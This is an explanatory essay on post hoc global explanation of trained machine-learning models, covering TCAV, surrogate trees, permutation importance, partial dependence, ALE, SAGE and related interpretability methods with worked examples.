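# Explaining a trained model as a whole without retraining it: flexibility, faithfulness and cost

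## What it means to explain a model after training

Explainable machine learning is the study of ways to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns models that have already been trained. For example, a hospital may own a network that grades photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic disease. The network works and nobody wants to rebuild it, but nobody can tell from its millions of parameters (the numbers set during training) why it gives the grades it does. A *post hoc* method explains such a model after training, without changing its parameters.

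Some post hoc methods explain a single prediction. Others describe the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. The best-known family of these uses concepts, which are properties people can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "female". For example, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, runs them through the model, and measures how its score for "zebra" responds to stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this procedure as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV.

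### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own stored parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, which are convenient to treat as one long vector. In an image network, a layer's output is a stack of grids, so Kim and colleagues flatten it into a vector. For example, a layer with 512 grids of 14 by 14 gives a vector of 100,352 activations.

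The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In an invented example, the last layer receives only two activations, 2 and 1. The "zebra" logit weights them by 1.5 and −0.5, so it equals 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The "horse" logit weights them by 0.5 and 1, so it equals 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The softmax then gives zebra a probability of about 62% and horse about 38%.

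Training sets a model's parameters. The engineer starts from more or less random values, feeds in labelled examples, computes how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treats a prediction as a function of the input and the parameters, and the parameters as a function of the training data. Explaining a model after training means holding the parameters fixed and studying how its predictions depend on the input.

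The direction of each training step comes from a gradient, which is a list of how fast one quantity changes when each of several others changes a little. In training, the gradient measures how the error changes with each parameter. A gradient used for explanation measures how a logit changes with each pixel or activation, while the parameters stay fixed. In the invented network, the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the two activations is (1.5, −0.5), so raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.15.

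One slow way to get such rates is to change one input value at a time and run the network again. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, changing one colour value of one pixel in a cat photograph from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so the whole gradient would take 150,529 runs. Backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the output, gives all the rates after one forward and one backward run.

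### Interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated two aims that people had both called "interpretability". The first is transparency, or understanding how the model works. This can mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that people can prove things about how its training behaves. The second is post hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily showing its mechanism. Lipton called the division useful but "not absolute", since some post hoc analyses try to uncover what particular parameters do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

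A model's type does not guarantee that it is transparent. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

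The owner of a working model can either switch to an inherently interpretable model or process the existing one in a way that yields insight, and the choice is mostly about cost. Kim and colleagues, who describe these two options, say that using only inherently interpretable models may be expensive for people who already have a high-performing model. Lipton likewise points out that one can interpret an opaque model after training without giving up any predictive performance.

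There is a decent argument for building concepts into a model during training instead of recovering them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict a set of named concepts first and then derive its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared this approach with training a probe, a small classifier, to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations. The probes did worse, with an average correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Even with a good probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes. Training with concepts therefore seems better for people who are still designing a model and know which concepts they will care about, but it doesn't help the hospital, whose model is already trained.

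Lipton also warns against trusting post hoc explanations just because they sound good. He compares them to the reasons people give for their decisions. Journalists and social scientists have found that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Someone who tunes an explanation method until it satisfies users may, intentionally or not, produce explanations that are plausible but false.

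### Three questions and six hard cases

Published definitions of "post hoc" agree that the method leaves the trained model unchanged. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes post hoc methods as ones that do not change the network under analysis. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes them as explaining a fixed model. Kim and colleagues require that the user neither retrain nor modify the model. However, a method can leave every parameter unchanged and still explain something other than the model.

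From here on, a method counts as explaining a model after training if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and explains the original model's output. The analyst may train something else along the way, so TCAV counts even though it fits a small linear classifier for every concept. Whatever the analyst trains can still introduce errors of its own without changing the model.

Suppose an analyst runs 100,000 loan applications through a network, records its decisions, and trains a decision tree as a surrogate to imitate them. The network is unchanged, but the analyst reads the tree instead. If the two agree on 95% of the applications, then for the other 5,000 the tree gives reasons for a decision the network did not make. Even where they agree, the tree may reach the decision differently. Šekrst and Geld (2026), writing about substitutes for language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders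 Identify Without Explaining*, point out that if two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, the test rates them as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the substitute match nothing in the original. Mucsányi and colleagues write that a sparse linear model standing in for a whole deep network is very easy to interpret but cannot be sound as a global explanation. A tree could in principle grow until it copied the network much more closely, but by then it would be no easier to read than the network. A surrogate therefore counts as a post hoc explanation only if the analyst measures how closely it follows the original and reports the figure.

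The label "post-hoc" is misleading for the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, because the method replaces part of the trained model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, froze a trained network and replaced its final classifier with a new one that receives only predicted concepts. The frozen part keeps its original parameters, but the model's predictions can change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model was right 70.1% of the time and the replacement 52.0%. On a set of skin-lesion images, the two were much closer, at 0.963 and 0.947 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hybrid version, which adds a second component with access to the full activations, reached 68.0% on CIFAR-100, but part of each class score then bypasses the concepts.

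Matching the old model's accuracy would not make the new model an explanation of it, because two classifiers that are each right nine times in ten can still disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random, meaningless concepts can reach competitive scores. Kůr and colleagues rightly place the non-hybrid version among models that are explainable by design. The hospital has an explanation of the model it uses only if it switches to the new one.

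A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned list. The analyst trains it on those activations without changing the model. But the rewriting is imperfect. Kůr and colleagues caution that when an analyst feeds reconstructed activations through the rest of the model and explains the result, the explanation describes that reconstructed predictor, whose output may differ from the original's. It therefore matters whether the analyst measures an effect in the reconstructed predictor or in the original model. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, which used a related kind of substitute network. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found a feature in the substitute that seemed to stand for Texas,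 suppressed it, and put one for California in its place. The original model then answered "Sacramento". The features came from the substitute, but the original model produced the changed answer, so the experiment counts as evidence about the original model.

More recent methods train a second model to describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation vector into English and the other to turn the English back into the vector. They reward the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, and they leave the original model unchanged. They note that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or even related to what the activation contains. Some descriptions also contain false details.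 For a passage about a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

Explaining a model also requires linking its activations to its outputs. To test this link, researchers took a description that indicated a rhyme on "rabbit", rewrote it to indicate "mouse" instead, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the original model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts.

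*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method, in which a fine-tuned copy of a language model answers questions about activations from the original or from variants of it. One test used twenty models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique, although its training included no activations from these models. It therefore extracts some real information from the activations, but it usually fails to name the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. Methods of this kind give post hoc accounts of a model's internal state, and a claim about the model's output needs a further experiment, such as the one with the mouse.

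The remaining two cases do not meet the definition. Some analysts measure a feature's importance by deleting it from the data, retraining, and seeing how far accuracy falls. Suppose a credit model has inputs for income and tax paid, which carry nearly the same information, and relies entirely on income. Without income, the retrained model will use tax instead and lose almost no accuracy. This shows that income hardly matters given the data and training procedure, but the original model still depends on it. A post hoc method would reveal that dependence by shuffling the income figures among the applicants and running the original model again, which would make its accuracy fall sharply.

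Fine-tuning a model to explain itself changes its parameters, so the explanation comes from a new model and, if true at all, is true of that new model. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tune the model's own weights when they train an oracle, but they take the activations from the model before fine-tuning. Much the same training would therefore count as post hoc only when the fine-tuned copy describes the original model rather than itself.

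| Method | Parameters unchanged? | Original output explained? | What else the analyst trains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Yes | Yes | A linear classifier per concept | Post hoc |
| Surrogate decision tree | Yes | As far as the tree agrees with the model | The tree | Post hoc, if the analyst reports the agreement |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Yes, except the replaced classifier | No, the new model's output | Concept vectors and a classifier | A new model |
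| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, if the effect shows in the original's output | The autoencoder | Post hoc on that condition |
| Second model that describes activations | Yes | No, only the activations | One or two copies of the model | Post hoc for activations |
| Retraining without a feature | No | No | A whole new model | Not post hoc |
| Fine-tuning the model to explain itself | No | No, the changed model's output | The model itself | Not post hoc |

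### What the analyst needs access to

Some post-hoc methods need more access to the model than an analyst has. The least demanding need only queries, in which the analyst sends inputs and reads outputs. Queries are enough to train a surrogate tree or test the effect of shuffling a feature, for any kind of model. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) calls such methods model agnostic, and calls methods that depend on a particular modelling algorithm model-specific. A customer who rents a commercial model over the internet can usually only query it. If the service returns scores and not just labels, the customer could slowly estimate a gradient over pixels by changing one value at a time. Ordinary queries do not, however, return the activations of a middle layer.

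TCAV needs a model's activations and the gradient of a class logit with respect to them, so whoever uses it must have the model's files and be able to run them. Methods that describe activations in words also need a copy of the target model's parameters to initialize the describing model.

An analyst can use TCAV without the model's training data. The concept may be defined with new pictures (Kim and colleagues report experiments with 30 images from a search engine), although the method also requires inputs from the class under study. An analyst who wants to trace a behaviour back to its cause may well need the original data. Early versions of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated from the model's activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The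 researchers needed the training data to confirm this, and there they found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the foreign language.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better answer. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with techniques that don't use those internals. The best of these had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle did at least as well on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but this simpler technique did better on the third.

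### The four goals of TCAV

Kim and colleagues set four goals. Accessibility means the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. Customisation means the method adapts to any concept, including ones nobody considered when training the model. Plug-in readiness means the method works without retraining or modifying the model. Global quantification means a single number can cover a whole class or set of examples, whereas many other methods explain one input at a time.

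The four do not include faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plug-in readiness comes closest because it keeps the model intact, but a method could meet that requirement and still describe the model completely wrongly. Mucsányi and colleagues, by contrast, put faithfulness, which they call soundness, first among the qualities of a good explanation. Elsewhere in their paper, Kim and colleagues do acknowledge that one challenge for any after-the-fact method is ensuring that the explanation correctly reflects the model's complex internals.

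Customisation is the goal that makes explaining a trained model hardest. TCAV turns any collection of images, even a random one, into a direction in the activations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added a statistical test to address it.

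## What makes an explanation global

Kim and colleagues aim for global quantification, which is one kind of global explanation. A global explanation is a claim about a stated population of inputs, such as every picture labelled "zebra" or every retina the hospital photographed last year, whereas a local explanation is a claim about one input. "The bright spots in this photograph raised the patient's grade" is local, while "bright spots raised the grade for most of last year's patients" is global.

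The analyst has to state the population because the correct explanation of a model can differ from one population to another. Suppose the retinal network reacts to brightness only in photographs from an old type of camera. Brightness then matters a lot in a clinic that still uses those cameras, but not at all in a clinic that has replaced them.

Global methods also differ in what they explain. Some show which inputs the model relies on, or how its output changes as one input rises. Others produce a simple rule that imitates the model, describe what its internal units respond to, or, like TCAV, identify the concepts that push it towards a class. Their results can seem to contradict each other even for a model with only two inputs.

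### Which inputs the model relies on

Shuffling the income figures in the earlier credit example was a case of permutation importance. Breiman introduced this method in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The importance of an input is the rise in the model's average error after its values are shuffled. Each shuffled value is still a real value of that input, but it is no longer related to the outcome in its row.

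Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the measure precisely and call it model reliance. Write L for the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error. For an input x1, the two quantities are:

e_orig = the average of L(y_i, f(x_i)) over all rows i

e_switch = the average of L(y_k, f(x_k with x1 taken from row i)) over all pairs of different rows i and k

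The importance is either the ratio e_switch / e_orig or the difference e_switch − e_orig. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the error. Breiman's single shuffle estimates e_switch from one random pairing of the rows, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pairing.

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, f = x1 × x2, and the true outcome is also their product, so the model makes no errors. Each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. After the analyst shuffles x1, it still has the right sign half the time, and the prediction is correct. The other half of the time the sign is wrong, so the prediction is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2, which gives x1 an importance of 2. The ratio of the two errors can't be used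 here because it would require dividing by 0. By symmetry, x2 also has an importance of 2.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a perfect model and squared error, permutation importance is the average squared change in the model's output. With independent inputs, this is twice the input's total index, an older measure of how much the output still varies once all the other inputs are fixed. The multiplying model's output has a variance of 1, and the total index of x1 is also 1, which gives the permutation importance of 2. Once x2 is known, x1 accounts for all of the remaining variation.

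### How the output varies with an input

Permutation importance doesn't tell the analyst whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence plot, which Friedman proposed in 2001, is meant to show this. The analyst sets one input to the same value v in every row, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(v) = the average of f(x_i with x1 set to v) over all rows i

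They repeat this for a range of values and draw the curve. For the multiplying model, setting x1 to +1 everywhere makes each output equal to x2, and setting it to −1 makes each output equal to −x2. Both average 0, so the curve is flat at 0 and x1 appears to have no effect, even though permutation importance has just shown that the model fails badly without it.

Both results are correct. Raising x1 from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 when x2 is positive and lowers it by 2 when x2 is negative. These two effects cancel in partial dependence because it averages the outputs, whereas permutation importance averages squared errors, which cannot cancel.

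An individual conditional expectation plot shows the cancellation by drawing one curve for each row. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that the partial dependence curve is exactly the average of these curves. For the multiplying model, half of them would slope up and half would slope down. With many rows, the analyst has to pick a sample of curves to look at and no longer has a single summary.

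### Sharing the credit among inputs

When inputs interact, it is hard to say how much each one contributes to the model's success. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes SAGE, a method that divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its members.

SAGE needs a way to run the model on only some of its inputs. Call the available inputs S. For the missing ones, the analyst fills in many plausible values and averages the model's outputs. The value v(S) is then the amount by which the inputs in S reduce the loss, compared with always predicting the model's average output. With d inputs in total, the SAGE score of input j is:

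φ_j = (1/d) × the sum, over every set S that leaves out j, of [v(S with j added) − v(S)] / (the number of sets of that size that leave out j)

The score for input j is the average improvement from adding j, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. There are too many sets of inputs to check them all, so Covert and colleagues estimate the score by sampling. They draw a row and a random order of the inputs, start from the average prediction, and reveal the row's inputs one at a time in that order. After each step, they credit the newly revealed input with the fall in loss. They repeat this for many rows and average each input's credits.

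For the multiplying model, the average prediction is 0 and its squared error is 1. Revealing one input doesn't reduce the error, because the other could still have either sign. Revealing the second reduces it to 0, so whichever input comes second gets all the credit. Each comes second half the time, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the total improvement, whereas the two permutation importances add up to 4.

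SAGE scores also show why the population matters. Covert and colleagues trained a model on records of a bank's marketing calls and tested it on a copy of the data in which the month was off by one. The importance of the month fell sharply, although the model had not changed. A drop like this can alert an engineer to corrupted data.

SAGE's advantage over simple shuffling (permutation importance) is less clear. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of inputs and checked how well each method's scores, added together, predicted the retrained models' performance. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On a set of credit records, permutation importance had a very slightly higher correlation. The test also favours scores that describe the information in the data, since a retrained model can use inputs that the original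 ignored.

### When two inputs carry the same information

The two inputs of the multiplying model are independent, which real inputs rarely are. If x1 instead always equals x2, and the outcome is their shared value, the data contain only two kinds of row, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The models f = x1 and f = x2 then both give the correct answer on every row.

Permutation importance nevertheless differs between the two models. Shuffling x1 raises the error of the first model from 0 to 2 and leaves the second at 0. Shuffling x2 does the opposite. The whole difference comes from rows like (+1, −1), which the shuffle creates but which never occur in the data. The analyst has therefore measured the model's behaviour partly on inputs from outside the population they meant to describe.

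For these two formulas, the result is still informative, because the first model uses x1 and ignores x2. A trained model is harder to judge, because training corrects its errors on the training data, but nothing ensures that its predictions are sensible where there are no data. In Hooker and Mentch's example of a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column would make the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

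Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important, and they were when all the inputs were independent. But when the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because it had the same form as the true formula and could extrapolate safely.

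The reason is easiest to see in a forest. Each tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. If x1 and x2 are nearly always both high or both low, almost no rows have a high x1 and a low x2. A box that covers this empty corner must extend to where there is data, which may be rows where both inputs are high or rows where both are low. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction in the corner is a mixture of the two. Even if the outcome depends only on x1, changing x2 moves the row into the corner and changes the prediction, so x2 looks important. Neural networks go wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on similar data, predictions differed much more between networks in the regions without data.

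Partial dependence has the same weakness, since it combines each value of an input with the other inputs' values from every row. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 rows in which x1 and x2 were almost equal and the outcome was x1 + x2², then fitted a decision tree to them. At low values of x1, the partial dependence curve was far too high because it included the tree's predictions for low x1 and high x2, where there were no rows.

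One could instead average the outputs only over rows whose real x1 is close to v. This avoids impossible rows, but because rows with a high x1 also have a high x2, the curve for x1 would include the effect of x2².

Apley's solution, which he later published with Zhu, is the accumulated local effects plot, or ALE. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of x1 into intervals that contain about equal numbers of rows, with borders z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on.
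2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, once with x1 moved to the upper border and once with it moved to the lower border, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. To get the height of the curve at v, add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains v. Then shift the whole curve so that its mean is 0.

As a formula, before the shift:

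ALE(v) = the sum, over intervals k up to the one containing v, of the average of [f(x_i with x1 = z_k) − f(x_i with x1 = z_(k−1))] over the rows i in interval k

Each row moves only a short distance, so the model's inputs mostly stay near real data. Subtracting also removes the effect of x2, because x2 is the same in both runs. On Apley's data, the ALE curves came close to the true straight line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. He repeated the exercise with neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

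ALE needs short steps, though. An input that only takes the values −1 and +1 has a single interval, so moving across it can produce the same impossible rows as a shuffle. ALE curves are also hard to interpret when inputs interact. Apley returns to the product x1 × x2, now with bell-shaped inputs whose correlation is ρ. For x1, partial dependence gives a flat line at 0 and ALE gives the parabola ρ(x1² − 1). He argues that neither is clearly more meaningful, and that the analyst should plot the joint effect of both inputs instead.

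### Replacing a value with a plausible one

Conditional methods apply a similar idea to importance scores. The analyst replaces x1 with a value that is plausible given the row's other inputs, rather than with a value from any row. For example, the analyst could shuffle the pregnancy column among women of similar ages. This keeps the altered rows within the original population, but the analyst needs to know how the inputs depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch, writing with Zhou, state this requirement in the title of the later version of their paper: variable importance "requires at least one more model".

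That extra model can either describe the inputs, as in conditional methods, or be a new version of the predictor trained without the input in question. Retraining avoids impossible rows, but it no longer explains the original model. In Hooker and Mentch's example of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important in the usual shuffling test but quite unimportant after retraining. The gap may partly reflect extrapolation, but the new model may also have used other inputs in place of temperature, as in the earlier example of income and tax.

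The most recent work on this problem is a paper that Borgonovo and colleagues submitted to a 2024 competition and posted in 2026. They start from a conditional method by Fisher and colleagues, which predicts x1 from the other inputs and shuffles only the prediction errors. This can still create values outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert every input to a bell-shaped scale according to its rank, shuffle the prediction errors on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the altered rows follow the original distribution exactly if a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs depend on each other. This roughly means that the converted inputs follow a joint bell curve, which real data need not do.

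One test of the conditional method used the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records with 13 inputs, and a linear regression that also included products of pairs of inputs. With ordinary shuffling, the most important input was the share of land zoned for large lots, with an importance of about 220. The house values have a variance of about 84, so shuffling this one input made the model much worse than guessing the average for every house. With the conditional method, its importance fell to about 0.7, and property tax and access to highways became the most important inputs.

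SHAP, a popular method that divides a single prediction among the inputs, had similar trouble with the same regression. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, it gave property tax a contribution of 448. For some of the altered rows used to compute that figure, the regression predicted absurd values, including −1000.

The effect of extrapolation depended heavily on the model. It hardly affected the random forest, and for a neural network it inflated some scores without changing which inputs came first. This seems to contradict Hooker and Mentch, who found linear regression safe and forests risky. The results probably differ because a regression that includes products of inputs can give enormous outputs for unusual combinations, whereas a forest only averages outcomes from its training data. A forest's errors are therefore limited in size, though they can still put the inputs in the wrong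 order. So the analyst can't tell from the type of model alone whether shuffling is safe.

Conditional methods have a drawback of their own, which the pair of models f = x1 and f = x2 makes plain. If x1 always equals x2, the only plausible replacement for x1 is the value it already has. Nothing changes, and both inputs get an importance of 0 in both models, although each model relies entirely on one of them. The scores for the two models under different methods are:

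| Method | f = x1: scores of x1 and x2 | f = x2: scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| SAGE, missing values from any row | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| SAGE, plausible missing values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

SAGE appears twice because there are two ways to fill in missing inputs. Covert and colleagues define it with plausible values, but they usually draw values from any row because this is easier. They note that drawing from any row can give race a score of 0 in a model that uses postal codes closely linked to race. Using plausible values can give race a positive score even though race is not an input to the model.

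Both answers are correct. Someone who wants to know which columns the model uses needs the first version, and someone who wants to know whether its success depends on information about race needs the second. The first is also useful if the relationship between the inputs might stop holding, because the models f = x1 and f = x2 would then give different outputs. But the first version is only as trustworthy as the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

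Fisher and colleagues instead study many models at once. They call the set of models that predict almost equally well a Rashomon set, and report the lowest and highest importance an input has across the set. If the set contains f = x1 and f = x2, the importance of x1 ranges at least from 0 to 2.

This range describes the prediction problem more than any one model, but it can help with a proprietary model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in their set relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did, which they could not check directly.

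### Trees that imitate the model

A surrogate tree gives the analyst a set of rules to read instead of a score or curve. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an early method that grows a decision tree by querying a trained neural network. Because the network labels the queries, the method isn't limited to the original training examples. The paper reported that the trees closely matched the networks' predictions while remaining comprehensible.

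*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a later version. The method first fits a statistical model to the training inputs so that it can generate new ones. The tree starts as a single leaf that always gives the most common answer. To split a leaf, the method generates new inputs that would reach it, labels them with the original model, and finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the labels. It keeps splitting the leaf that offers the largest gain until the tree reaches a chosen size.

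They judge the tree by how often it agrees with the model on test inputs that played no part in building it:

agreement rate = (number of test inputs on which the tree and the model give the same answer) / (number of test inputs)

On the mountain car control problem, the agreement rate was 81.3%, compared with 78.6% for a standard tree-building method. For problems with two classes, the measure is instead the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On prostate cancer data, the tree scored 0.900 against the random forest it imitated, but the forest scored only 0.749 against the true answers. A faithful tree also copies the model's mistakes, as an explanation should.

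Building a tree one split at a time can fail on the multiplying model. A tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 would reproduce the model perfectly, but the first split is useless by itself, since half the outputs are +1 and half are −1 for either value of x1. The method of Bastani and colleagues stops when no split offers a gain, so with unlimited samples it would stop at a single leaf and agree with the model only half the time. That low agreement rate would at least show the analyst that the tree had missed something. With limited samples, the method might make the first split by luck.

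The rules can also change from one run to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions matched exactly when they used 2,000 generated inputs per split, and 67% matched when they used 20,000. The older method they compared it with reached 25%. Even with 20,000 inputs, about a third of the questions in one tree would differ in another, so a single question near the bottom is weak evidence about the model.

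### What the units encode

All the methods so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Network Dissection* (2017) instead maps what the units inside an image network encode. A unit is one of the grids in a layer's output. The method needs a set of images in which people have outlined and named things such as lamps, wheels or patches of grass. For each unit, the analyst finds the parts of the images where it is most active and compares them with the outlines. If a unit is mostly active on lamps, it gets the label "lamp".

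The result is global because each label summarises a unit's behaviour over the whole set of images. But a label, like a description of activations in words, doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise, for example, a living room. The labels also cover only things that people have outlined in the images, so a unit that responds to something else gets a poor label or none.

### What each average hides

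Each of these summaries must be some kind of average, because one number or curve represents thousands of inputs. The information lost depends on what the analyst averages.

| Summary | What the analyst averages | What the average can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Rises in error after shuffling | The direction of an effect, and whether it comes from impossible rows |
| Conditional importance | Rises in error with plausible replacements | Reliance on an input that others duplicate |
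| Partial dependence | Outputs with one input fixed | Opposite effects that cancel |
| ALE | Small changes in output among nearby rows | Opposite effects that cancel among those rows |
| SAGE | Falls in error over all orders of the inputs | Whether inputs help alone or only together |
| Surrogate tree's agreement rate | Matches between tree and model | Where the mismatches are |
| Network Dissection | Overlap between a unit's activity and outlined regions | A unit's other responses |
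| TCAV | The share of a class with positive concept sensitivity | How large each sensitivity is |

SAGE gives the clearest example of two different models with the same summary. If the model adds its inputs instead of multiplying them, f = (x1 + x2)/√2, and the outcome follows the same formula, revealing either input halves the error and revealing the other removes the rest. Each input again scores 0.5, even though an input is useful by itself only in the adding model. Permutation importance does distinguish the two models, scoring each input 1 in the adding model and 2 in the multiplying one.

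An average over a population can hide what happens in a small group. If an input matters for only 1% of patients, and shuffling it raises their error by 2, the overall error rises by 0.02. The 5,000 loan applications on which the earlier surrogate tree disagreed with its network might be all the applications from self-employed people. The tree would then match the network on 95% of applications overall but on none from that group. Calculating the average separately for each group would reveal the problem, provided the analyst thinks of the right groups.

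Averages of slopes can also miss jumps in a model's output. Hooker and Mentch point out that if no observed input lies close to the threshold where the output jumps, the slope will be small at every observed input, however large the jump is. This is relevant to TCAV, which also relies on slopes, measured in the direction of a concept.

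## Concepts defined by example: how the TCAV method works

TCAV finds a concept's direction from examples. An analyst can therefore test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, even if the network has no "striped" output and nobody labelled its training pictures as striped or plain. Kim and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018.

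### From pictures to a direction

The first half of the method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, and random pictures to serve as counterexamples.
2. Choose a layer, run all the pictures through the network, and record the layer's activations for each one.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to a length of 1. This vector is the CAV.

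A linear classifier gives each activation vector *a* the score w · a + b, where w is a list of weights, w · a is the sum of each weight times the matching activation, and b is a constant. The classifier labels the vector "striped" if the score is positive, so its boundary is where the score is 0. Moving along the boundary doesn't change w · a, so w is at right angles to the boundary. The analyst can therefore read the CAV off the trained weights. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, suggests a support vector machine or logistic regression, two standard kinds of linear classifier.

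The random pictures help because the classifier can't separate the two sets by anything they share. But it can still use features other than stripes that distinguish the striped pictures. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from Google's PAIR research group, gives the example of striped pictures that all happen to show T-shirts. The vector then partly represents T-shirts. Using plain T-shirts as counterexamples fixes this, because only the stripes differ.

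An analyst can repeat these steps at several layers and compare the classifiers' accuracy on pictures held back from training, which gives a rough idea of where the network represents the concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours did well at every layer, whereas those for people and objects did better at later layers. High accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept to recognise zebras, so the second half of the method tests this.

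### From a direction to a score

The chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns a picture x into the activations f(x). The second part, h, turns those activations into the zebra logit. If v is the CAV, the concept sensitivity of the picture is:

S(x) = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

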